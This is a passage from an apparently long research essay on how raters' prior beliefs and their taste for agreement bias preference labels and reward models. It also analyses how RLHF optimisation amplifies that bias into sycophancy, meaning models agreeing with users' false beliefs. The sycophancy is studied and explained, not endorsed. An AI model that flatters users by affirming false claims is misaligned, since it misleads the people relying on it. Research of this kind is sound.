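| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| How well done: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
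| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done and said the mixed evidence had strengthened its view. The biased ratings have replicated well, but the strengthening of views seems to depend on asking people to estimate their own change of mind. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found strengthening in people's own reports of attitude change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after reading has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

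The original experiment also had no comparison group, because everyone read both studies. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned about 680 people to read different numbers of studies for and against deterrence. Among those with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each contrary study lowered it by 0.24. Among those with the most extreme views, contrary studies lowered it by 0.31 and supportive ones raised it by 0.15, though that increase was too small to distinguish from no effect. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

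People can therefore think poorly of an unwelcome study and still learn from it, as exact updating requires. Even if the two sides had moved apart, this would not have shown that they were reasoning badly. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, and Jern and colleagues both argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can polarise.

In the 1979 experiment, students on both sides at first moved towards whatever result they saw. The card reporting deterrence made supporters 1.3 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points more favourable. After reading the details and criticisms, however, opponents said that the same study had made them 0.9 points less favourable. The difference may therefore come from how people treat the flaws they find or are shown.

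### Do people look harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments?

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, timed 54 University of Michigan students as they read 14 short arguments for and against seven positions. One argument was that the death penalty should be kept because it ensures that a criminal will never commit another crime. The students had to rate how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they agreed with it. The researchers had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier.

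On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent longer reading them. The exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks for drivers, which students said they knew relatively little about. When students then listed their thoughts about some of the conclusions, those who disagreed with a conclusion generally wrote more, and most of what they wrote was objections.

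Edwards and Smith think the extra scrutiny can be rational, because looking for a fallacy takes effort and is worthwhile only if the chance of finding one is high enough. If exposing a fallacy is worth five times the effort of looking, it makes sense to look when the chance of success is above 20 per cent. The chance is more likely to be that high when the argument's conclusion seems false.

But the researchers don't think everything the students did was rational. Many students made the same objection several times in different words, as if repeating it made it stronger. The researchers also doubt that people always reach their views on subjects such as abortion by a sound process.

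The low ratings are harder to defend than the extra reading time. The arguments came from no particular source, so the students had little reason to infer a source's competence from whether they agreed with it. If they had answered the question as asked, their prior belief in the conclusion should not have affected their ratings unless they had found a real flaw in the argument. But they may have reported how convinced they were after reading, which for a Bayesian would depend on the prior.

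### Why ratings cannot separate inference from taste

High ratings for agreeable material may reflect either inference or a *taste for agreement*, meaning enjoyment of having one's views confirmed. Michael Thaler, an economist whose experiment tries to separate the two, puts both into one formula. In simplified form, it is

log-odds that a source is truthful = log-odds before the message + log-likelihood ratio + φm

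Here m is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how much such wishes affect their judgement. If φ is zero, the model reduces to Bayes' rule. An experimenter who sees only the final rating can't tell how much of it comes from the likelihood ratio and how much from φm. Since people often believe what they would like to be true, both terms usually move the rating in the same direction.

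For example, the judge with a prior of 0.7, who had no preference for agreement, thought an agreeing source had a 55 per cent chance of being perfect and a disagreeing one 42 per cent. Someone who had no opinion about the claim but wanted it to be true could have given much the same answers.

The same difficulty affects research on expert judges, including Koehler's scientists. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results, and found them strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, had 94 people predict a study's outcome before reading about it, and these people rated the methods more highly when the result matched their prediction. In both studies, people would have judged this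 way whether they took a surprising result as a sign of hidden mistakes or simply disliked it.

Measuring priors more precisely would help only if the experimenter also knew how much agreement should affect the rating. An experiment can avoid this problem by making agreement uninformative, or by creating a situation where people who want accuracy would act differently from people who want agreement.

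### Messages that give a Bayesian nothing to learn

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) reports an experiment in which a message's agreement with participants' beliefs gave them no information about whether its source was truthful. Participants first answered a question with a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the US murder rate in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that never did, and participants estimated the probability that it came from the truthful one.

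Because of how participants had chosen their guess, a Bayesian would reason that

- P("higher" from the truthful source) = P(answer is higher) = 1/2
- P("higher" from the lying source) = P(answer is lower) = 1/2

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message provides no information about its source. This is true however firmly someone believes that crime rose or fell, because their guess already takes that belief into account. It is also true for people who give their priors too much weight or the evidence too little. But a Republican who wants the murder rate under Obama to have been high may still find "higher" more believable.

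Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with 987 Americans who passed attention checks. Those who preferred one party thought messages that favoured it were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was between the levels for favourable and unfavourable political messages. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main findings.

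Participants even trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones on the political topics. True messages told them which way their guess was wrong, and false messages gave the opposite direction. If people's guesses already lean towards what they would like to be true, a false message encourages them to lean further.

Thaler's participants might have given answers that favoured their party rather than answers they believed. To check this, Thaler let half of them guess again, for money, after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow messages that favoured their party. People who only wanted to show support for their party would have had no reason to do this, since they could already have shown it with their first guess. Participants also spent about the same time, roughly 15 seconds, on welcome and unwelcome messages. A preference for agreement can evidently affect judgement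 without the extra scrutiny that Edwards and Smith observed.

One weakness is that the result depends on people knowing the midpoint of their own beliefs. A Bayesian who thought the two sources equally likely would show a 9-point gap if the true answer had a 54.5 per cent chance of lying on their party's side of their guess, instead of 50. So a small error could produce the gap if people tended to make it in the same direction. Thaler acknowledges that this could happen if people guessed hastily and then moved closer to their party's position when the message made them think again. The equal reading times are some evidence against this, but they don't rule it out.

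### When accuracy and agreement conflict

In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) created a conflict between the two motives. They told American voters about an official estimate that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty but eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Some voters learned of a *Boston Herald* article that reported both figures. Others learned of one that reported only the job losses, which suggested a right-wing slant. The researchers then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter of articles from the newspaper. A second experiment used coverage of a Republican healthcare plan to suggest a left-wing slant.

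Readers should be less interested in a slanted newspaper if they want only accuracy, but more interested in one that leans their way if they want only agreement. About 5,000 people took part, and the table compares those who learned of slanted coverage with those who learned of balanced coverage.

| Voters | Suggested slant | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
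|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Biden | Left | −0.72 | −2.6 |
| Trump | Left | −0.54 | −5.2 |
| Trump | Right | −0.17 | +0.5 |

Between 16 and 19 per cent of people signed up after learning that the coverage was balanced, so the largest fall in demand was nearly half. The two small changes, which occurred when the slant matched the voters' politics, were not statistically significant.

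Concern for accuracy alone does not easily explain the results for Biden voters. They thought a left-wing slant made the newsletter almost as inaccurate as a right-wing slant did. If their interest had fallen in proportion to perceived accuracy, the left-wing slant would have reduced their sign-ups by about 7 points instead of 2.6. Trump voters thought a right-wing slant barely reduced accuracy, so by the same calculation, it should have reduced their sign-ups by less than 2 points. Taken alone, their results are therefore compatible with caring only about accuracy.

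Chopra and colleagues used both experiments to estimate how much weight people give to accuracy and to agreement with their beliefs. They estimated 41 per cent for accuracy and 59 per cent for agreement, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an even split. Among Biden voters without a college degree, agreement explained almost all the demand.

Someone who wants to be right may also have good reason to read a like-minded source, as the example of the two slanted newspapers showed. Chopra and colleagues accept that their main results could in theory fit such a motive. But when they asked people why they chose to subscribe or not, hardly anyone gave such a reason.

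The experiment measured what people wanted to read rather than what they thought was true. Biden voters wanted a left-leaning newsletter nearly as much as a balanced one, even though they considered it less accurate. Likewise, a rater asked only which of two answers is better could choose the one they enjoy while knowing the other is more accurate.

### Recent experiments on argument quality

Research from 2025 and 2026 compares the effect of belief with the effect of the argument itself. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans to rate the truth of eight political claims on a seven-point scale. The participants then read a 75-word argument for each claim and rated how well the evidence supported the conclusion on a six-point scale. Half the arguments were good, and the rest were inconsistent,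 with evidence against their own conclusion in the middle.

Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Each extra point of belief in the claim added 0.20 to the rating, so someone who thought a claim extremely true rated the argument for it 1.2 points higher than someone who thought it extremely false. The researchers had suspected that arguments people agree with remind them of further support, which they confuse with what they have read. A surprise memory test provided little evidence for this explanation.

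*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three related experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. In the first, people's beliefs affected their ratings of arguments about three times as much as argument quality did. In the second, it made no difference whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments. In the third, the inconsistent arguments for the left-wing and right-wing positions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, but people still gave higher ratings to the version that ended with their own side's conclusion.

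Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same pattern in two experiments on immigration with 840 British adults. People who were favourable towards immigrants rated pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and people opposed to immigrants did the reverse.

These experiments show that belief has a large effect, but not whether people infer that agreeable arguments are better or just like them more. Deans-Browne and colleagues say the effect need not be irrational, because a Bayesian model of argument evaluation also gives prior beliefs a sizeable role. Because the texts were matched, it is hard to attribute the ratings to differences in evidence, but people may again have been reporting how convinced they were of the conclusion.

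### Which predictions hold?

People with stronger priors favour belief-consistent material more, as the Bayesian model predicts. In Edwards and Smith's study, the correlations between belief and rated strength ranged from 0.38 to 0.78 in absolute value on the five issues that showed the bias. Students with moderate views also tended to favour their own side.

But a taste for agreement could produce the same trend. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for people who barely preferred one party to the other, rising to about 14 for those who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. A Bayesian would have shown no gap, however partisan. Edwards and Smith also ran a second experiment, with 85 students who had similar knowledge of the death penalty. Among students who disagreed with an argument, those who felt strongly about the issue rated the argument lower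 than the others did, although their opinions were no more extreme. In the Bayesian model, feelings matter only if they show that someone is surer of their opinion than their answer on the opinion scale suggests.

The model adds the prior log-odds to the log-likelihood ratio, so the prior should contribute the same amount however strong the evidence is. Consistent with this, Deans-Browne and colleagues found that belief affected ratings of good and inconsistent arguments about equally. The prior's influence should grow only when people have to choose between two answers and the evidence does little to separate them.

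The ratings suggest how people might make such choices. If someone rates a claim 6 on the belief scale and its opposite 2, belief gives the argument for their own side an advantage of 0.8 points. The difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one is 0.68 points, so they would prefer an inconsistent argument for their own side to a good one for the other. With beliefs of 5 and 3, the advantage is only 0.4 points, so they would prefer the good argument for the other side. This fits the prediction, but the participants rated single arguments and never chose between two.

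Thaler's 9 points are the best estimate here of the gap that inference leaves unexplained when people judge whether something is true. Inference alone can produce a much larger gap. If the messages in that experiment had been about a claim that people believed with probability 0.8, a Bayesian would have considered an agreeing message 80 per cent likely to be truthful and a disagreeing one 20 per cent, a gap of 60 points. That gap is so large because the source is either always right or always wrong, which makes agreement unusually informative. For the judge with a prior of 0.7 who was deciding whether a source was perfect or only fairly good, inference produced a gap of only 13 points. In that case, a taste for agreement as strong as the one Thaler measured would matter almost as much as inference.

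That estimate comes mostly from topics on which people want their party to be right. Few raters want it to be true that muscle turns into fat, so inference probably explains more of their bias on such questions than on political ones. Preference datasets rarely record what a rater believed before reading the answers, let alone what they wanted to be true, so researchers can't use them to check this directly.

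## What does a reward model learn from many raters who share a prior?

Preference datasets contain labels from many raters. Several may label the same pair, but more often they label different pairs on similar subjects, and the reward model in effect averages their judgments. Averaging removes independent errors, but not a false belief that most of the raters hold.

### Twenty-five raters and one belief

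The classic argument for pooling judgements is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that a majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

Suppose 25 raters each assign a prior of 0.8 to answer a, and beliefs of this kind are true 80 per cent of the time. Each rater forms an independent impression of the two answers, with d = 1, and the answer with at least 13 votes wins. The table compares three groups of raters, one of which follows the threshold rule using this shared prior.

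| How the raters label | One rater is right | A majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Use a prior they all share | 81% | 80% |
| Ignore the prior | 69% | 98% |
| Use priors whose errors are independent | 81% | over 99.9% |

When the shared belief is true, the majority almost always picks the true answer. When it is false, each rater picks the true answer only 19 per cent of the time, and the chance that 13 or more do is about 1 in 5,000. The majority is therefore right about as often as the belief is true. It does slightly worse than a single rater, who sometimes receives an impression strong enough to overturn the prior.

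Raters who ignore the prior are individually less accurate, but they make different mistakes, so the majority outvotes those who are wrong. Using the prior makes a single rater most accurate, but it can make the pool much less accurate.

The third group shows that the damage comes from sharing the prior. These raters also use priors of 0.8 that are right 80 per cent of the time, but each rater's prior is wrong independently of the others. Their priors therefore add information, so pooling their judgments works even better than pooling impressions alone.

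*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general version of this result. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that what the voters share makes each of them less than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the example, this happens whenever the shared belief is false, so the error rate can't fall below 20 per cent.

The votes of the first group still contain useful information, but the majority rule discards it. On average, about 24 of the 25 raters choose a when it is true and about 20 when it is false. Someone who knew the raters' prior and the strength of their evidence could reject a whenever three or more raters voted against it, and would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

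### Should a rater label differently in a group?

A rater who cares about the pooled result may need to label differently than they would alone. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) shows that it can be irrational for everyone to vote sincerely, even when all the voters want the better alternative to win.

*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) explains that a vote matters only when it is decisive, so a rational voter should ask what would be true in that case. With 25 raters, one vote is decisive when the other 24 split evenly. If those 24 all use the shared prior, an even split is extremely unlikely unless the belief is false, so the remaining rater should choose b, whatever their own impression.

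If the other 24 raters ignore the prior, an even split among them favours neither answer, and the last rater should use the prior as if working alone. This raises the pool's accuracy from 97.8 to 98.1 per cent. But if all 25 raters do this, accuracy falls to 80 per cent. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich argue more generally that departing from one's private evidence may help only when a single member does it.

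Preference raters usually can't reason this way because they don't know how many others will label similar pairs, what those people believe, or how the developers will combine the labels. A rater told to pick the answer more likely to be true can do that honestly and competently without knowing that doing so makes the combined data worse.

### When the same text misleads everyone

The 98 per cent figure assumes that the raters' impressions are independent once we know which answer is true. That is optimistic, because raters who compare the same two answers read the same words. A false answer with a plausible detail about camera filters may impress nearly all of them.

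*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) applies this objection to courtrooms. Real jurors all see the same evidence, whereas Condorcet's theorem in effect assumes that each has a separate clue about whether the defendant is guilty. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors doesn't produce a new clue.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because voting removes mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct the evidence itself.

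This weakens the case for asking raters to ignore their priors. Suppose the text of the two answers accounts for a quarter of the variance in raters' impressions, and differences between the raters account for the rest. The majority view of a very large group of raters would be right 84 per cent of the time if they ignored the prior and 81 per cent if they used it. If the text accounted for half the variance, the figures would be 76 and 82 per cent, so using the prior would be better. The two approaches are equally accurate when the text accounts for about a third.

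Whether a shared prior makes the raters' pooled votes less accurate depends on what else the raters share. It does the most harm when they know different things about the answers, because without the shared prior their combined votes could have revealed the truth.

### Why agreement between raters can mislead

In the first example, two raters who share the prior choose the same answer 89 per cent of the time, while two who ignore it agree 57 per cent of the time. However, the majority is right less often among raters who share the prior. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, and a developer who used it to choose between these groups would get less accurate majority answers.

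Raters can make the same mistake without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because the voters never communicate. Shared evidence, concepts and assumptions also produce correlated votes, so two raters on different continents who grew up hearing that muscle turns into fat may both get it wrong.

A standard formula measures how much information correlated judgements contain:

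effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For raters who share a prior of 0.8, ρ is about 0.65, so 25 of them are equivalent to about 1.5 independent raters. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 1.6. The formula describes how much the average vote varies across questions, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

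Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used this formula to study AI judges, which now produce many preference labels. They made ten judges by giving five open-weight models two kinds of instructions each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

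*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a legal benchmark. AI models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. Human raters may make more varied errors, but these results show that when members of a group share mistakes, the majority can be wrong on many questions that at least one member answers correctly.

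*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* separates two easily confused effects, a shift in the overall preference and a loss of information from correlation between raters. If a fraction f of labels come from raters whose probability of preferring an answer has moved by δ, the overall preference moves by f × δ, even if every rater labels independently. Correlation between raters doesn't change this shift, but it leaves fewer independent observations for measuring it. In one illustration, 1,000 workers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent workers.

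That paper offers a hypothesis, not measurements, about raters working under stress, but the same arithmetic applies to raters who share a belief. Checks based on agreement won't remove the resulting shift, because they flag the raters who don't share the belief. *JABER* (2026) presents a quality-control method that accounts for this. When judges agree with a label, the method keeps estimating both the probability that the label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias.

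### What if raters have different priors?

Real raters won't all have a prior of 0.8. Suppose some raters, the believers, give the false claim a probability of 0.8 and the rest, the doubters, give it 0.2, still with d = 1. Under the threshold rule, believers choose the false answer 81 per cent of the time and doubters 3 per cent. The false answer gets more than half of the votes only if over 60 per cent of the raters are believers.

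A varied group of raters therefore protects against misconceptions that are common but not dominant, and much less against those that nearly everyone holds. Recruiting people from more countries or professions helps only if the new raters have different beliefs about the question, which they may not for a claim about muscle and fat.

### From labels to scores

A reward model learns scores that reproduce how often raters choose each answer, so the scores depend on the size of the majority as well as which answer the majority prefers. The effect of a prior on these scores is easiest to calculate exactly when raters match probabilities and all receive the same impression from the answers.

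Each of these raters chooses a with log-odds of logit(p) + L, and the Bradley-Terry model turns those log-odds into a difference in scores. With enough labels, therefore,

score of a − score of b = logit(p) + L

The reward model learns the raters' shared prior as part of the reward. With a prior of p = 0.8, an answer that supports the shared belief starts with an advantage of 1.39 points, before anything else in the text counts for or against it.

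Suppose the evidence favours the true answer, b, with L = −1. This is an impression about 2.7 times as probable if b is true as if a is true. The difference in scores is then

1.39 − 1 = +0.39

The false answer scores higher, although everyone who compared the answers found the true one more convincing. About 60 per cent of the labels favour the false answer. If raters had reported only their evidence, they would have chosen it 27 per cent of the time, and the score difference would have been −1. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of +0.39.

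The scores also depend on how raters choose. If threshold raters all had the same impression, they would all choose the same answer, and the Bradley-Terry difference would grow without limit unless training limited it. If their impressions vary independently, with d = 1, the false answer gets 81 per cent of the labels and an advantage of 1.46 points. With the same variation, matching raters would give it 68 per cent and an advantage of about 0.75. Threshold raters are individually more accurate than matching raters, but when their shared belief is false, their labels produce a larger reward for the false answer.

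### The mixed-pair bias statistic

A prompt has many possible answers, so a reward model needs to score more than two. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' tilt on a given prompt by looking at *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's stance and the other corrects it. For the Bradley-Terry model, their *mixed-pair bias statistic* is

B = average of ln(probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer / probability that they prefer the correcting one)

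The average covers only mixed pairs (one agreeing answer and one correcting answer), weighted by how often the policy would produce each answer before preference training.

Their Theorem 4 connects B to the reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. It assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and preferences that some set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce exactly. Under these assumptions, the reward gap is positive if and only if B is positive, and the proof shows that the two are equal. When the fit is exact, the difference between any two scores is the log-odds of preferring one answer to the other, and averaging these differences over the mixed pairs gives the reward gap.

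The theorem makes it possible to calculate when Bayesian raters will produce a reward for sycophancy. Suppose the user states a false belief to which the raters also give a prior of p. They match probabilities, and everyone receives the same impression from each pair. Under the normal model of evidence, L averages −d²/2 over pairs in which the belief is false, so

B = logit(p) − d²/2

With p = 0.8 and d = 1, this is 1.39 − 0.5, or 0.89, so the reward favours agreement. When d exceeds about 1.67, it no longer does, and a threshold rater rejects the false answer more often than not. The answers have to be informative enough to overcome the prior. Adding more raters doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on their number.

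Theorem 5 covers preferences that Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce exactly. Let ε be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the true probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer and the probability that the fitted scores imply. If all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

The denominator is there because log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1, where a small error in a probability can cause a large error in the score. For example, if B is 0.39 and all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the reward gap must be positive when the average error is below 3.5 percentage points. If the error is larger, the gap could still be positive, but the theorem no longer rules out a reward that favours correction.

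### Why winning more comparisons may not be enough

Shapira and colleagues give two counterexamples to simpler versions of these claims. One shows that agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose four in five agreeing answers beat a correction 75 per cent of the time. The fifth contains an obvious blunder, such as saying that muscle turns into fat overnight, and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers win 60 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are

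0.8 × 1.10 + 0.2 × (−4.60) = −0.04

A few comparisons lost by a wide margin outweigh many won by a narrow one, so a developer who counted only how often raters preferred agreement would get the direction of the reward gap wrong.

The mathematical result holds however often agreement wins, but the cases it describes become implausible when agreement wins nearly always. With only two kinds of agreeing answer, as in this example, agreement could win 90 per cent of comparisons and still have a negative reward gap only if the bad answers won less than once in 10^18 comparisons. The counterexample therefore matters mainly when raters modestly prefer agreement.

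In the other counterexample, the Bradley-Terry model fits badly. Of the four answers, a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. Raters prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent of the time, and c to b 64 per cent of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can rank the preferred answer higher in all three pairs.

B is +0.32 here, mostly because raters overwhelmingly prefer b to d, so their preferences favour agreement on average. But the fitted scores can't reproduce that result without contradicting the other comparisons, and they imply that b beats d only 58 per cent of the time. The resulting reward gap is −0.07, which means the learned reward slightly favours correction.

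Such misfits can also arise without circular preferences, when raters with different priors are pooled, even if each rater follows the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose half the raters give a claim a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.05. An answer that agrees with the claim and an equally convincing correction each win half of the comparisons between them. A second agreeing answer is more convincing than the first, and raters on both sides prefer it to the first 88 per cent of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, it should then beat the correction 88 per cent of the time too. It wins only 64 per cent of the time, because most raters who reject the claim still prefer the correction.

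### A fixed opinion or a habit of agreeing?

If raters think muscle turns into fat, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to favour answers that say so. This differs from learning to agree with users, since those raters would tend to favour the same answer even for a user who doubted the claim.

Comparing prompts on the same topic can separate these possibilities. Suppose one user believes the claim and another rejects it, but the available answers and their evidence are otherwise the same. If a shared prior is the only source of bias, B has the same size for both prompts but opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues point out that B can instead be positive for both. A shared prior can't explain that pattern, so the cause must include something that changes with the user's stance, such as politeness or raters who treat the user's opinion as evidence.

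A fixed set of beliefs can still teach a general habit of agreeing if users and raters usually believe the same things. Suppose matching raters have priors of 0.8, the answers contain no useful evidence, and users state the belief that raters hold in 80 per cent of prompts. Agreeing answers then win

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent

of the time. A reward model that could detect only whether an answer agreed with the user would give agreement a bonus of about 0.75 points. One that recognised every topic could fit the labels better by giving each popular belief its own bonus of 1.39 points and agreement none.

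Actual reward models presumably fall between these two. The difference matters most on unfamiliar topics, where a bonus for agreeing would still apply but an opinion about muscle would not. If users held the raters' belief in only half of the prompts, the first model would learn no bonus for agreement.

Users are also often right, which gives raters a good reason to prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may reward agreement for the right reason, but a model may still learn to associate agreement with reward more broadly. Such a model could favor agreement with false claims even if raters had judged every pair correctly.

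### When the rater wrote the prompt

The link between the user's stance and the rater's belief is strongest when the user and the rater are the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people label the answers to their own prompts, an arrangement they call *author coupling*. This conjecture is untested.

Under author coupling, a reward model can learn to favor agreement even if raters don't share a prior. Suppose half of them believe that muscle turns into fat, half believe it doesn't, and each writes a prompt that states their belief. Every rater then has reason to prefer the answer that agrees with their own prompt. When developers pool the labels, the raters' opinions about muscle cancel out, but the preference for agreeing with whoever asked remains.

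Independent raters would help more when the misconception is less common. We return to a false belief with L = −1, where believers have a prior of 0.8, everyone else has a prior of 0.2, and all of them match probabilities. If believers both write the prompts and label the answers, the agreeing answer scores 0.39 points higher than the other answer. If independent raters label the answers and 30 per cent of them are believers, it scores 1.17 points lower. If 90 per cent are believers, it scores 0.18 points higher. The two answers score equally when about 81 per cent of the raters are believers.

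This calculation assumes that politeness to the user does not affect ratings and that people hold the beliefs they state, which may not be true of paid prompt writers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report differences between datasets that are consistent with the conjecture. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, where workers chose as if they had written the requests, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

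But Anthropic's figure for those invalid claims was only 3.4 points, although its workers also played the user. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers, instructions and raters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of raters writing their own prompts. A direct test would record the prior beliefs of each prompt's author and an independent rater, then have both label the same pairs.

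## Why does optimising a policy against that reward enlarge the bias?

With a reward gap of 0.39, as in the earlier example, a policy that copied the raters' choices would give the false answer about six times in ten. Optimising the policy against the reward can make it give that answer almost every time. This calculation takes the learned reward as fixed, so it applies whatever caused the gap.

### How training reweights the answers

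For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues describe the last stage of training as a search for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL divergence of π from π₀

Here π₀ is the starting policy. The *KL divergence* is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives. A larger β weakens the penalty, so β measures optimisation pressure.

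Finding the best policy takes one step of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − (1/β) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where r(y) is the reward, must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

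where Z is the average of e^(βr) under π₀ and makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. One extra point multiplies the weight by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 10.

### The change in agreement as a covariance

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of A is the policy's rate of agreement. After training, this rate is the average of A × e^(βr) under π₀, divided by Z. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so subtracting the starting rate gives Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1:

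change in agreement = covariance of A and e^(βr) under π₀ / Z

Agreement rises if agreeing answers tend to have higher weights. The right-hand side involves only the reward and the starting policy, so a developer could estimate the change before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for other measures of behaviour. In its tests, fewer than 1,000 sampled answers per prompt were typically enough to predict the gain in reward.

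With two groups of answers, the theorem becomes simpler. Suppose the starting policy agrees with probability s, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in agreement = s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

or, in odds,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the ratio of weights as the likelihood ratio. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits this interpretation to Tomasz Korbak and co-authors.

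Suppose 30 per cent of the starting policy's answers agree that muscle turns into fat. Every agreeing answer scores 0.39 points more than every correction, and scores don't vary within either group, so the ratio m₁/m₀ is e^(0.39β). The table compares this 0.39-point gap with the gap of −1 that the same raters would have produced if they had reported only their evidence.

| β | Agreement, gap of +0.39 | Agreement, gap of −1 | Average, half the prompts of each kind |
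|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 14% | 26% |
| 5 | 75% | 0.3% | 38% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.002% | 48% |

These values of β are not extreme. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set the penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a β between 10 and 100. They calculate that if a policy starts out giving two answers equally often and 80 per cent of raters prefer one of them, training with β = 10 will make the policy give that answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that exaggerating the majority's view can help when raters disagree only because of random errors, because it then acts like a majority vote. However, it also exaggerates the effect of any mistaken prior that the raters share.

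The log-odds show how. If raters match probabilities and all receive the same impression L, the policy's log-odds of agreeing after training are

logit(s) + β(logit(p) + L)

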